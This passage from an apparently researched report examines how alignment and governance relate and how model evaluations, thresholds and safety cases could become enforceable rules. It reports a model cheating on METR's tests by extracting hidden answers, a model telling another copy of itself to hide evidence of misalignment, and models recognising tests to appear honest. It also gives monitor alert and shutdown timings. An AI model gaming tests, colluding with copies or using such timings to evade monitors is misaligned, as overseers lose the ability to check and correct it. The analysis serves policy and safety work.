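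But the survey's reason for including governance in alignment doesn't cover all of governance. It argues that deep learning systems bring serious risks, that misalignment is a significant source of those risks, and that alignment research and practice address misalignment. A footnote adds that misuse and negligence are also sources of risk. If someone uses an image generator to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, the system has done what its user intended, so in the narrow sense nothing is misaligned. Yet a law against this is plainly AI governance. The survey's governance chapter deals with existing and future AI risks in general, so either the chapter is broader than the field that contains it, or alignment has to mean more than doing what users and developers intend.

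Governance takes up about 5 pages of the survey, compared with about 16 for learning from feedback and 13 for assurance. That balance is reasonable in a survey of alignment research, but it would be a poor model for a merged field because it would make the study of treaties or export controls a small part of someone else's discipline.

### Alignment as a governance problem

Travis LaCroix of Durham University reverses the relationship in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who may not do what the principal wants. Economists attribute much of this problem to gaps in information, though the usual explanation is that the two have different goals. If the employer could see everything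 the employee knows and does, she could in theory write a contract that made him serve her interests even if his goals differed from hers. When she can't see all of this, he may do the wrong thing even if they want the same result.

In LaCroix's account, the AI system is the agent. Unlike an employee, it has no goals of its own, only an objective that people wrote for it, which is always a stand-in for what they want. Alignment can then fail along three axes. The objectives axis covers bad stand-ins, the information axis covers failures that happen because people can't observe or check what the system is doing, and the principals axis concerns whose interests the system serves.

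LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. A police department wants to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime directly, so the system learns from past arrests. Arrest records partly measure where the police have been. The system sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. This is a failure of the objective, but it also involves information and interests, because the people who live in those neighbourhoods have the least access to the system and the least power to correct it. LaCroix argues that fixing one axis doesn't necessarily fix the others, and may make them worse. For example, consulting more groups makes the objective harder to write down.

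Several familiar alignment problems belong on the information axis. Scalable oversight is a case of non-verifiability, where the principal can't check whether the work meets the goal. Being unable to observe a system's internal operations is like being unable to watch an employee work, a problem economists call moral hazard. Adopting a model without understanding its abilities is like hiring someone without being able to judge their skills, a problem known as adverse selection.

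LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as they affect a greater variety of people. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its target is narrow, researchers can define it precisely, and few people have conflicting interests in it. He offers the hypothesis as a claim about how the axes interact, not as a theorem, and supports it with a handful of examples.

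LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a governance problem, and he assigns institutions to each of its axes. Regulators, standards bodies and liability law affect which objectives developers pursue. Audits, interpretability standards and incident reports spread information. Public consultation and democratic oversight help decide who the principals are, meaning whose interests count. Some philosophers have suggested that people might agree on a fair procedure for choosing a system's goals even if they never agree on the goals. LaCroix replies that this would help only with the principals axis, since the system's objective could still be a bad stand-in for the chosen goals and the system could still be opaque.

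*Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a related approach called full-stack alignment, which involves assessing whether the AI system, the organisation that runs it and the wider institutions around it all serve public values. A recommendation algorithm can do exactly what its owner wants and still cause harm because the owner's business depends on exploiting users. Wa Nkongolo calls regulation a "value translation layer" that turns democratic principles into duties such as impact assessments. This translation is close to operationalisation in the grid of Reuel and colleagues, but Wa Nkongolo treats it as part of alignment.

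LaCroix is persuasive about predictive policing, where better engineering alone would not settle whether the police or the residents should decide what the system is for. His account of opacity is less convincing. He says that opacity and unverifiability are features of organisations, their incentives and how they distribute resources, and not simply technical limitations. That is true when a company keeps its training data secret. But a company that has every parameter of its own model still can't read the model's goals from them, and a new institution couldn't either without a better method. LaCroix accepts that very complex systems may be opaque in a way that no feasible check can overcome.

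He also argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, nobody can measure how misaligned a system is, even in principle. If people could reliably measure the gap between the stand-in and the true goal, they could use that measure to write a better stand-in. He may well be right about a complete measure, but a regulator rarely needs one. A test can show that a model lied to its supervisor in a particular case without measuring how far the model is from human values as a whole.

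The structural view would exclude almost nothing if it were used to define the field. It classifies failures and institutions, and gives a funder little help in deciding whether a research project belongs. LaCroix says he wants to complement technical work, not replace it, so his argument is better as a reason for alignment researchers to study institutions than as a plan for a department.

### Which alignment?

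In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) find at least three ideals behind the word "alignment", though all of these schemes assume it is one thing. The first is that systems reliably do the tasks people give them. The second is that systems don't create or worsen bad trends in society in the settings where people use them. The third is that future systems don't pursue harmful goals of their own and take control. LaCroix's predictive policing example fits the second ideal, while Byrnes and others who fear superintelligence mostly have the third in mind.

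These ideals sometimes conflict. People worried about misinformation want language models to make fewer false statements, but research toward that goal also makes systems more competent and perhaps better at working against their overseers. Someone worried about takeover may therefore object to it unless it comes with extra precautions. Because of such conflicts, Jha and her co-authors want separate conferences and reviewer pools for the different ideals. They also warn researchers not to confuse divisions of scientific scope with disagreements over policy.

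If alignment research already contains groups whose goals conflict, adding governance would give reviewers an even wider range of work to judge, which is a problem for advocates of a merger. A merged field might still be useful, but its members would have to specify which kind of alignment it is about, and governance researchers who care about discrimination might choose differently from those who care about extinction.

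### A shared agenda without a merger

The Singapore Consensus avoids most of these disputes. It came out of a meeting in May 2026, the second in a series, and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They work for frontier developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The document describes itself as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, not a policy document.

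The research falls into four areas: looking for dangers (risk assessment), building trustworthy systems (development), monitoring and intervening after release (control), and preparing society for failures and misuse (societal resilience). The contributors added societal resilience as a separate area in the 2026 edition because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough. It includes work on incident response and, more tentatively, on institutions for AI agents.

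A guide for policymakers connects these areas to particular policy problems. For open-weight models, it recommends that developers filter dangerous material out of training data and test what people could do by deliberately retraining a model for harm, both before release. It also recommends tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, and stronger defences in society for when those tools fail. People with different training could work on these problems without agreeing whether their work is alignment or governance.

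Some of the document's conclusions are about institutions, although its subject is science. It says the science on AI-generated child abuse images is comparatively mature, and the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This is close to Casper's position, but he was one of the document's three lead writers, so it is not independent support for him. Still, a large and varied group put its name to the document.

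Agreement was probably easier because nobody had to give anything up. A company and a government institute can both say that testing and resilience matter without settling who should pay for them or be in charge. The agenda is good evidence that the two kinds of researchers can agree on what to study, but much weaker evidence that they could agree on a curriculum, a set of journals or a common budget.

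### Six projects, sorted

The three boundaries classify the same work differently. In the table, "probably" marks a placement that a paper's definitions imply but the paper does not state.

| Project | Reuel and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | LaCroix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Inside if it supports evaluation or audits, outside if it only improves a model | Assurance | Information axis |
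| Tamper-resistant open weights | Inside, under security | No clear place, though open-source models come under governance | Probably principals axis |
| Chip location checks | Inside, under verification | Probably governance | Probably information axis |
| Deception tests | Inside, under assessment | Assurance | Probably information axis |
| Liability law | Part of AI governance but not technical, though tools for tracing responsibility are inside | Probably governance | Objectives axis |
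| Scalable oversight | Probably outside | Learning from feedback | Information axis |

Chip location checks and liability law count as governance in every source, but the sources classify the other four projects differently. Reuel and colleagues treat deception tests as governance work, while Ji and colleagues put them in assurance, a category separate from governance. The same split applies to interpretability, though for Reuel and colleagues its classification also depends on who uses it. Tamper-resistant models are hard to place in Ji and colleagues' alignment survey because they are a product of training but their purpose is to prevent misuse. LaCroix would probably ask whose wishes a model should serve after its release. The sources differ most on scalable oversight, which is central to alignment for Ji and colleagues but outside technical AI governance for Reuel and colleagues.

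The choice of categories affects estimates of how much money goes to governance. Suppose a funder gives each of the six projects the same amount. Under the alignment survey's categories, a third of the budget goes to governance, or half if tamper-resistant models count. Under Reuel and colleagues' categories, the share is two thirds, or five sixths if the interpretability project is for auditors. LaCroix could call all of it governance. Anyone who argues that governance is underfunded compared with alignment, or the reverse, therefore has to say how they sorted the projects.

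The field's boundaries also change what applicants write. If a funder pays only for technical AI governance, a researcher with a new interpretability method can qualify by promising a tool for auditors. Sometimes that would improve the project, because auditors and developers need different things, but sometimes it would change only the application. A funder could guard against this by asking which auditor or regulator would use the tool and what access to the model they would have.

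The choice of boundary matters most for scalable oversight, because Casper thinks this research may do harm. A funder who adopts the narrower definition never has to decide whether he is right, since the work is someone else's responsibility. In a merged field, one committee might have to compare scalable oversight with chip location checks and liability law, and would need a view on whether it makes the world safer. That would be uncomfortable, but it could be an advantage of merging, because each group can now fund its own work without answering the other's objections.

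For hiring, the skills a project needs matter more than whether it is called governance or alignment. Reuel and colleagues list their open problems by the background each one suits. They direct chip location checks to cryptographers and hardware engineers, who could do that job well with little knowledge of alignment. Liability law mainly needs lawyers. Reliable evaluations and tamper-resistant models need machine-learning researchers, and interpretability and scalable oversight fairly clearly do too. All four projects that change sides therefore compete for the same people.

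However, the label may determine who employs these researchers. A developer needs deception tests to find out whether its training has worked, and can hire someone to build them. Reuel and colleagues want outsiders to test models as well, so that developers are not the only ones evaluating their own models. A researcher with the right skills could take either job, but she would need to work outside the developer to be free to publish results that reflect badly on it.

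## Turning tests of models into enforceable rules

To give a deception test legal force, people have to connect seven things: a feared harm, a property of the model that could cause it, a test for that property, a threshold, a duty that begins at the threshold, evidence that the developer has met the duty, and a sanction if it hasn't. Lawyers can write the duty and the sanction with fairly little help, but defining the property, test and threshold takes machine-learning researchers and statisticians. Mistakes in those three usually carry through to enforcement, because an inspector will apply a badly chosen threshold as strictly as a good one.

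### From a harm to a property

Choosing the harm is mostly a political decision. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The EU's AI Act has no such figures. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission expects providers of the most advanced models to address large-scale harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

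Engineers can't test a model before release for the deaths it might cause, so someone has to decide which testable property of the model would make that harm more likely. For example, people might lose control of AI if it automated AI research and improved faster than anyone could check. The property to test might be the ability to finish long software and research tasks without help. Choosing the right property takes knowledge of how AI research works and how accidents develop. If the choice is wrong, the rule will miss the danger even if every later step works.

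The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, lists such properties. According to *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the list has 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as offensive hacking) and nine propensities (things it tends to do, such as seeking power). The Code also covers how the setting in which people use a model can make harm easier.

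Prandi and colleagues found that the Code has no formal mapping from its broad risks to these properties, so they made one. They linked cyberattacks, for example, to hacking skill, the use of software tools, autonomy, lawlessness and power-seeking. Their mapping is plausible, but another team could defend a different one. A developer that disliked a test result could also argue that the test measured the wrong property.

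### Tests that people wrote for other purposes

To see whether tests for these properties exist, Prandi and colleagues looked at benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They selected five that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to the companies' public documentation, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions in total.

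That is too many to sort by hand, so the team used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. Three models labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The team then used it to label every question.

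On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count under more than one heading. Only 31 questions in the whole collection tested hacking skill, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

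Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions on loss of control as a whole, or 0.4% of the total. Even this count overstates the coverage, because 813 of the questions came under misalignment with human intent, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still work against its operators.

These figures show that a developer could report excellent results on well-known public benchmarks and give a regulator almost no evidence about the harms that the Commission lists. They don't show that nobody tests for dangerous abilities, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, private evaluations, attacks by expert testers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity test that appears in their own list of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

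The study also shows how a measurement can go wrong. The labelling model marked 9,502 questions as testing the ability to process several kinds of media, which made up 81% of its capability labels. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of these questions only describe something visual in words, such as a geometric diagram, and so don't test that ability. Without that category, the count of capability labels falls from 11,696 to 2,194. Most labels in the largest capability category were wrong despite a good agreement score on the sample, and a regulator who saw only the totals would not have known.

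### Thresholds on compute and on capability

Once a test exists, someone has to choose the value at which a duty begins. Legislators have mostly avoided testing capability by using training compute instead. The AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is still in force, but exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, explains that under the Commission's guidelines a provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do. Under the text as of July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs in the class if it has "high impact capabilities" according to appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also put a model in the class by its own decision, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

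The EU's legal criterion is therefore capability, and a compute threshold determines who bears the burden of proof. Above the threshold, the provider must show that its model does not meet the capability criterion. Below it, the Commission must show that the model does, which requires staff who can run or at least judge an evaluation.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update* reports that SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws.

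Compute is attractive because engineers can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and California's after about 167 trillion. The developer knows both numbers, and the calculation doesn't require an agreed definition of intelligence. A developer might hide a large run by spreading it over many sites, but the run's compute could still be calculated the same way once it was detected.

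A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as the relation between compute and danger changes. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could reach the ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP with 1.25 × 10²⁴, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss the model. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant part of the Act, includes a recital that the threshold should change with algorithms and hardware and be supplemented with measures of capability. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figures when necessary. The Commission needs forecasters and machine-learning researchers to decide when an amendment is necessary, and if it acts late, the law will cover the wrong models.

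A threshold on measured capability would be more directly related to the harm. Companies already use such thresholds voluntarily. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement, and describes corresponding safeguards. But a capability threshold can apply only after the developer has trained and tested the model. By then the developer has already spent the money, and a thief could have stolen the model. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on many choices about how to run and score the test.

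A legislature could use both compute and test results. A compute threshold would determine which developers have to test their models, since compute is known early and is easy to check, and the test results would determine what those developers have to do next. Errors in the threshold would then matter less, because the developer of a harmless model above it would have to do little more than run an evaluation. A dangerous model below the threshold would still be exempt unless a regulator had the power to bring it under the rules, as the Commission does.

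### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship (METR, 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it using a fixed collection of software tasks. The time horizon is about the most relevant public measurement for the harm of runaway AI research.

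The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

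METR normally counts a cheated task as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as a success gave more than 270 hours. METR also tried discarding the cheated attempts, which gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Suppose a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. No such law exists, but a capability threshold implies this sort of rule.

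| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate above 40 hours? | Whole interval above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None published | Yes | Unknown |

The same model, behaving the same way on the same tasks, would fall above or below the threshold depending on how cheated attempts are scored, which few legislators would think to specify. The outcome would also depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator had to show that the whole interval was above 40 hours, the duties would not apply to the model even with the cheated attempts discarded. If the developer had to show that the whole interval was below 40 hours, it would fail with those attempts discarded, and under METR's standard method the top of the interval would be right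 around 40 hours.

How cheating is scored has a large effect on the measured time horizon, which is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheated tasks are excluded. Tasks of this length would therefore be beyond the model's time horizon under the first method, within it under the second and exactly at it under the third.

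The right way to score cheating on a test depends on the harm the law is meant to prevent. If the worry is that AI will automate research, it is reasonable to count a cheated task as a failure, because a model that finds the answer key has done no research. If the worry is hacking or escape from supervision, breaking into the test demonstrates the dangerous skill. Counting it as a failure would give a model that cheated more a lower score, which could exempt it from the duties. A statistician can explain these consequences, but needs to know which harm the legislature feared before recommending a method.

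METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considers 270 hours far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* put it, you would expect to weigh a little more with your boots on, but you would question a scale that went from 130 pounds to over 3,000.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research, and that it did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this expert judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the general trend. A law that recognised only the number could not have used this judgement. The Commission's power to classify a model by decision allows for such judgements, though a provider would probably find them easier to challenge than a count of FLOP.

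### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a worse problem for a regulator than the scoring problem, where the model cheated fairly openly. A model with evaluation awareness may behave well for as long as it detects signs of a test.

The effect on a rule is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Let p be the rate at which a model deceives its users in real use, and r the share of test cases that it recognises as tests. If it is always honest when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as usual, the tester will measure a rate of

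m = p(1 − r)

Suppose the true rate is 5% and the law allows 2%. A model that recognises 60% of the test cases will score 2% and pass. If it recognises 90%, it will score 0.5%, well below the limit.

A regulator who knew r, the share of tests the model recognises, could estimate the true rate of deception by dividing the measured rate by 1 − r. But this estimate is unreliable when r is high, because a small error in r then causes a large error in the result. A measured rate of 0.5% implies a true rate of 5% if r is 90%, and 10% if r is 95%. If the model recognises every test, testing can't reveal the true rate.

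Lawyers can require an estimate of r, but producing one takes alignment research. One method is to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. METR had access to this for GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, but it published no rate. Such a rate would be a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers could also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal workings, or build tests that a model can't tell from ordinary use.

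According to METR's report, OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

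That reasoning is sound, but it makes a rule harder to design. A threshold on detected misbehaviour rewards a falling rate, which on METR's account can mean either that the model has improved or that the monitoring has stopped working. The Commission seems to have noticed the problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

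### Training towards the measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A regulation that relies on a test score makes that score a target for companies with a lot of money at stake.

Developers have trained towards tests even without legal pressure. Prandi and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report, which confirmed that GPT-4's training included data from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and a systematic study that found signs of memorised test data in many leading models. Earlier research also found that high scores on safety benchmarks often reflect a model's general ability and size. Researchers have used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such scores as progress in safety.

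A developer that needs a high safety score has a reason to train on questions like those in the test, but one that needs a low score for a dangerous ability has a reason to test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. METR believes that the prompts and exact wording of tasks can influence even how often a model cheats. Under a 40-hour rule, a developer could therefore stay under the limit by making the model less dangerous or by making the test less effective, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

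Hiding questions makes it harder for a model to pass a test by memorising the answers. An examiner can publish the kinds of task, the scoring method and a few sample questions, and keep the rest secret. If a model then gets 90% on the published questions and 60% on secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the published questions. The secret questions have to be protected from the model as well as its developer. GPT-5.6 Sol found out about tests that METR had hidden from it, so people who write secret tests now need security engineers to protect the tests while the model is taking them.

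Changing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks but makes scores harder to compare. A score of 70% this year may not mean the same as 70% last year, and a developer whose model fails will say that the examiner changed the standard. Examiners in other fields handle this by repeating some old questions alongside the new ones and using the results to adjust the scale. AI evaluators could do the same, but the old questions are the most likely to have leaked.

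The AI Act's *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But standardised tests are easier for developers to prepare for. The best reading is probably that the procedure should be standard, while the questions should be secret and change over time. The developer then couldn't run the whole evaluation alone, because whoever runs it sees the questions.

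Keeping test questions secret or changing them does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, because a model that has never seen a question may still recognise that it is being tested. If developers train against a deception test until the model passes, they may get an honest model or one that deceives only when nobody seems to be checking. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. A regulator who fined companies for alarming passages in a model's reasoning would give them a strong reason to start such training. It may be better to use some signals only to decide where to investigate further, and not in training or penalties. Alignment researchers would have to say which signals those are, and auditors would need access to training records to confirm that a developer had not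 used them in training.

### Duties, evidence and sanctions

After the threshold, lawyers have more to do, but technical problems still come up. The EU requires providers to test their models, report incidents and reduce the risks they find. In California, according to Brookings, a developer must publish a report before release on a model's capabilities and the results of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

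Small changes to a rule's wording can exclude the information researchers most need. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of critical incident to those that actually cause harm. A model's failed attempt at something dangerous may therefore fall outside those categories, although an engineer would learn nearly as much from it as from a successful one. This would be like reporting plane crashes but not near misses. Sparing companies and officials many trivial reports is a fair reason for the narrower wording, but someone who knew which failures are early warnings could have defined the categories more carefully.

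Both systems rely heavily on developers for evidence of compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The argument for this is that companies have most of the expertise and that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Ziosi concedes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. Civil society groups and researchers raised a similar concern about the EU in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They said the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

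Outside evaluation is only a partial solution if the developer sets the terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For such work to serve as evidence for a regulator, a contract or law would have to give the evaluator access and remove the developer's veto. Drafting it would require both a lawyer and an engineer who knows what access the test needs.

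Within a month of the Commission gaining its powers on 2 August 2026, its AI Office sent formal questions to model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

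The EU can impose much larger penalties than California. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a violation in California. A single Californian fine would cost such a company less than many of the precautions the law is supposed to encourage, so deterrence depends more on publicity and on fines for repeated violations.

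A large fine helps only if the evidence survives a legal challenge. In the 40-hour example, the developer's lawyers would quote METR's own statement that none of its figures were robust. California's law also exempts misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published only the 11.3-hour figure could probably defend it, since it came from METR's standard method.

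Political pressure may also discourage regulators from bringing difficult cases. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced a fine against Google under a law other than the AI Act. Campaigners answered that the whole system would lose credibility if the Commission never used its penalties.

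Regulators will probably start with the breaches that are easiest to prove. The AI Office sent its other set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and anyone can see that a document is missing. It would be harder to show that a company released a model with a dangerous ability, because the office would have to defend its choice of property, test, scoring method and threshold against the company that knows the model best.

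## Using alignment evidence to decide on training and release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as nascent.

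OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moved the idea closer to practice. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

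### The parts of a safety case

The argument starts with a claim that someone could dispute, such as "this model will not cause serious harm during its training". The author breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. A good author also looks for rebuttals, which are reasons a claim could be false even though the evidence is accurate. For example, a model may have passed an honesty test only because it recognised the test. Someone with the authority to refuse then reads the argument and decides.

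*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the main arguments a developer can make for a system's safety: that the system isn't capable of catastrophic harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the system wouldn't use its capabilities to cause it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at first thought capability tests were enough for severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control, because models at the time lacked the necessary abilities.

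In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At least for hacking, OpenAI can no longer rely on a model's lack of ability to show that it is safe. A safety case for such a model has to depend on safeguards and alignment, and good evidence about those is harder to get than evidence about ability.

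### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a developer plans a long reinforcement learning run in which a model writes and runs code. The top claim is that the model will not seriously harm anyone outside the company during the run. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's technical guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring, and each can supply a sub-claim.

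| Part | Sub-claim | Main evidence | A possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model will rarely attempt anything harmful | Reviews of training tasks and graders, alignment tests | The tests missed a rare failure, or the model recognised them |
| Containment | If it makes an attempt, it will stay inside the research systems | Trial attacks on those systems | The model has become more capable since the trials |
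| Monitoring | If it gets out, staff will stop it before it does serious harm | Alarm times in past incidents and in replays of them | The monitors missed other incidents entirely |

Work on alignment starts with the training data. OpenAI suggests that AI agents and people check the tasks for quality, and that developers adjust the graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set limits that block the run when exceeded. The automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

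These checks can show that a run doesn't reward the kinds of cheating reviewers looked for, but they are much weaker evidence about rare behaviour. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a model may have problems too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to appear in use.

A standard calculation shows how large that gap can be. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. So 10,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3 in 10,000. In a run with 10 million actions, that rate would allow about 3,000 bad ones. To lower that limit to one, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests. Even those would count only if the tests resembled the run and the model couldn't tell the two apart.

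OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a long-running model inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and so depends heavily on containment.

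Developers gather evidence about containment by deliberately attacking their research systems. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to carry out these attacks, and it now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. Repeated attacks can show that the known ways out are closed to a model about as capable as the attackers, but they can't show much about the model a month later, because training is meant to make it more capable. A safety case that was sound when the run began can therefore go out of date before it ends, so the developer has to keep testing and be willing to stop the run.

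Monitoring provides the most concrete numbers. OpenAI's system begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that a central control can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Together, these steps can take about an hour from detection to halt. If everything works as planned, monitoring can support a claim about harms that take several hours to develop, but not about harms that take ten minutes.

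OpenAI also replayed the records of a serious July incident through its expanded monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the most damaging step. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what the monitors had to catch. A separate incident in September was a fairer test. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how many incidents the monitors missed.

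Some monitors are themselves AI models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that people may struggle to understand and check oversight that developers have handed over to AI. A full safety case that relies on AI monitors would also need to show, with evidence, that those monitors are reliable.

### Combining the evidence

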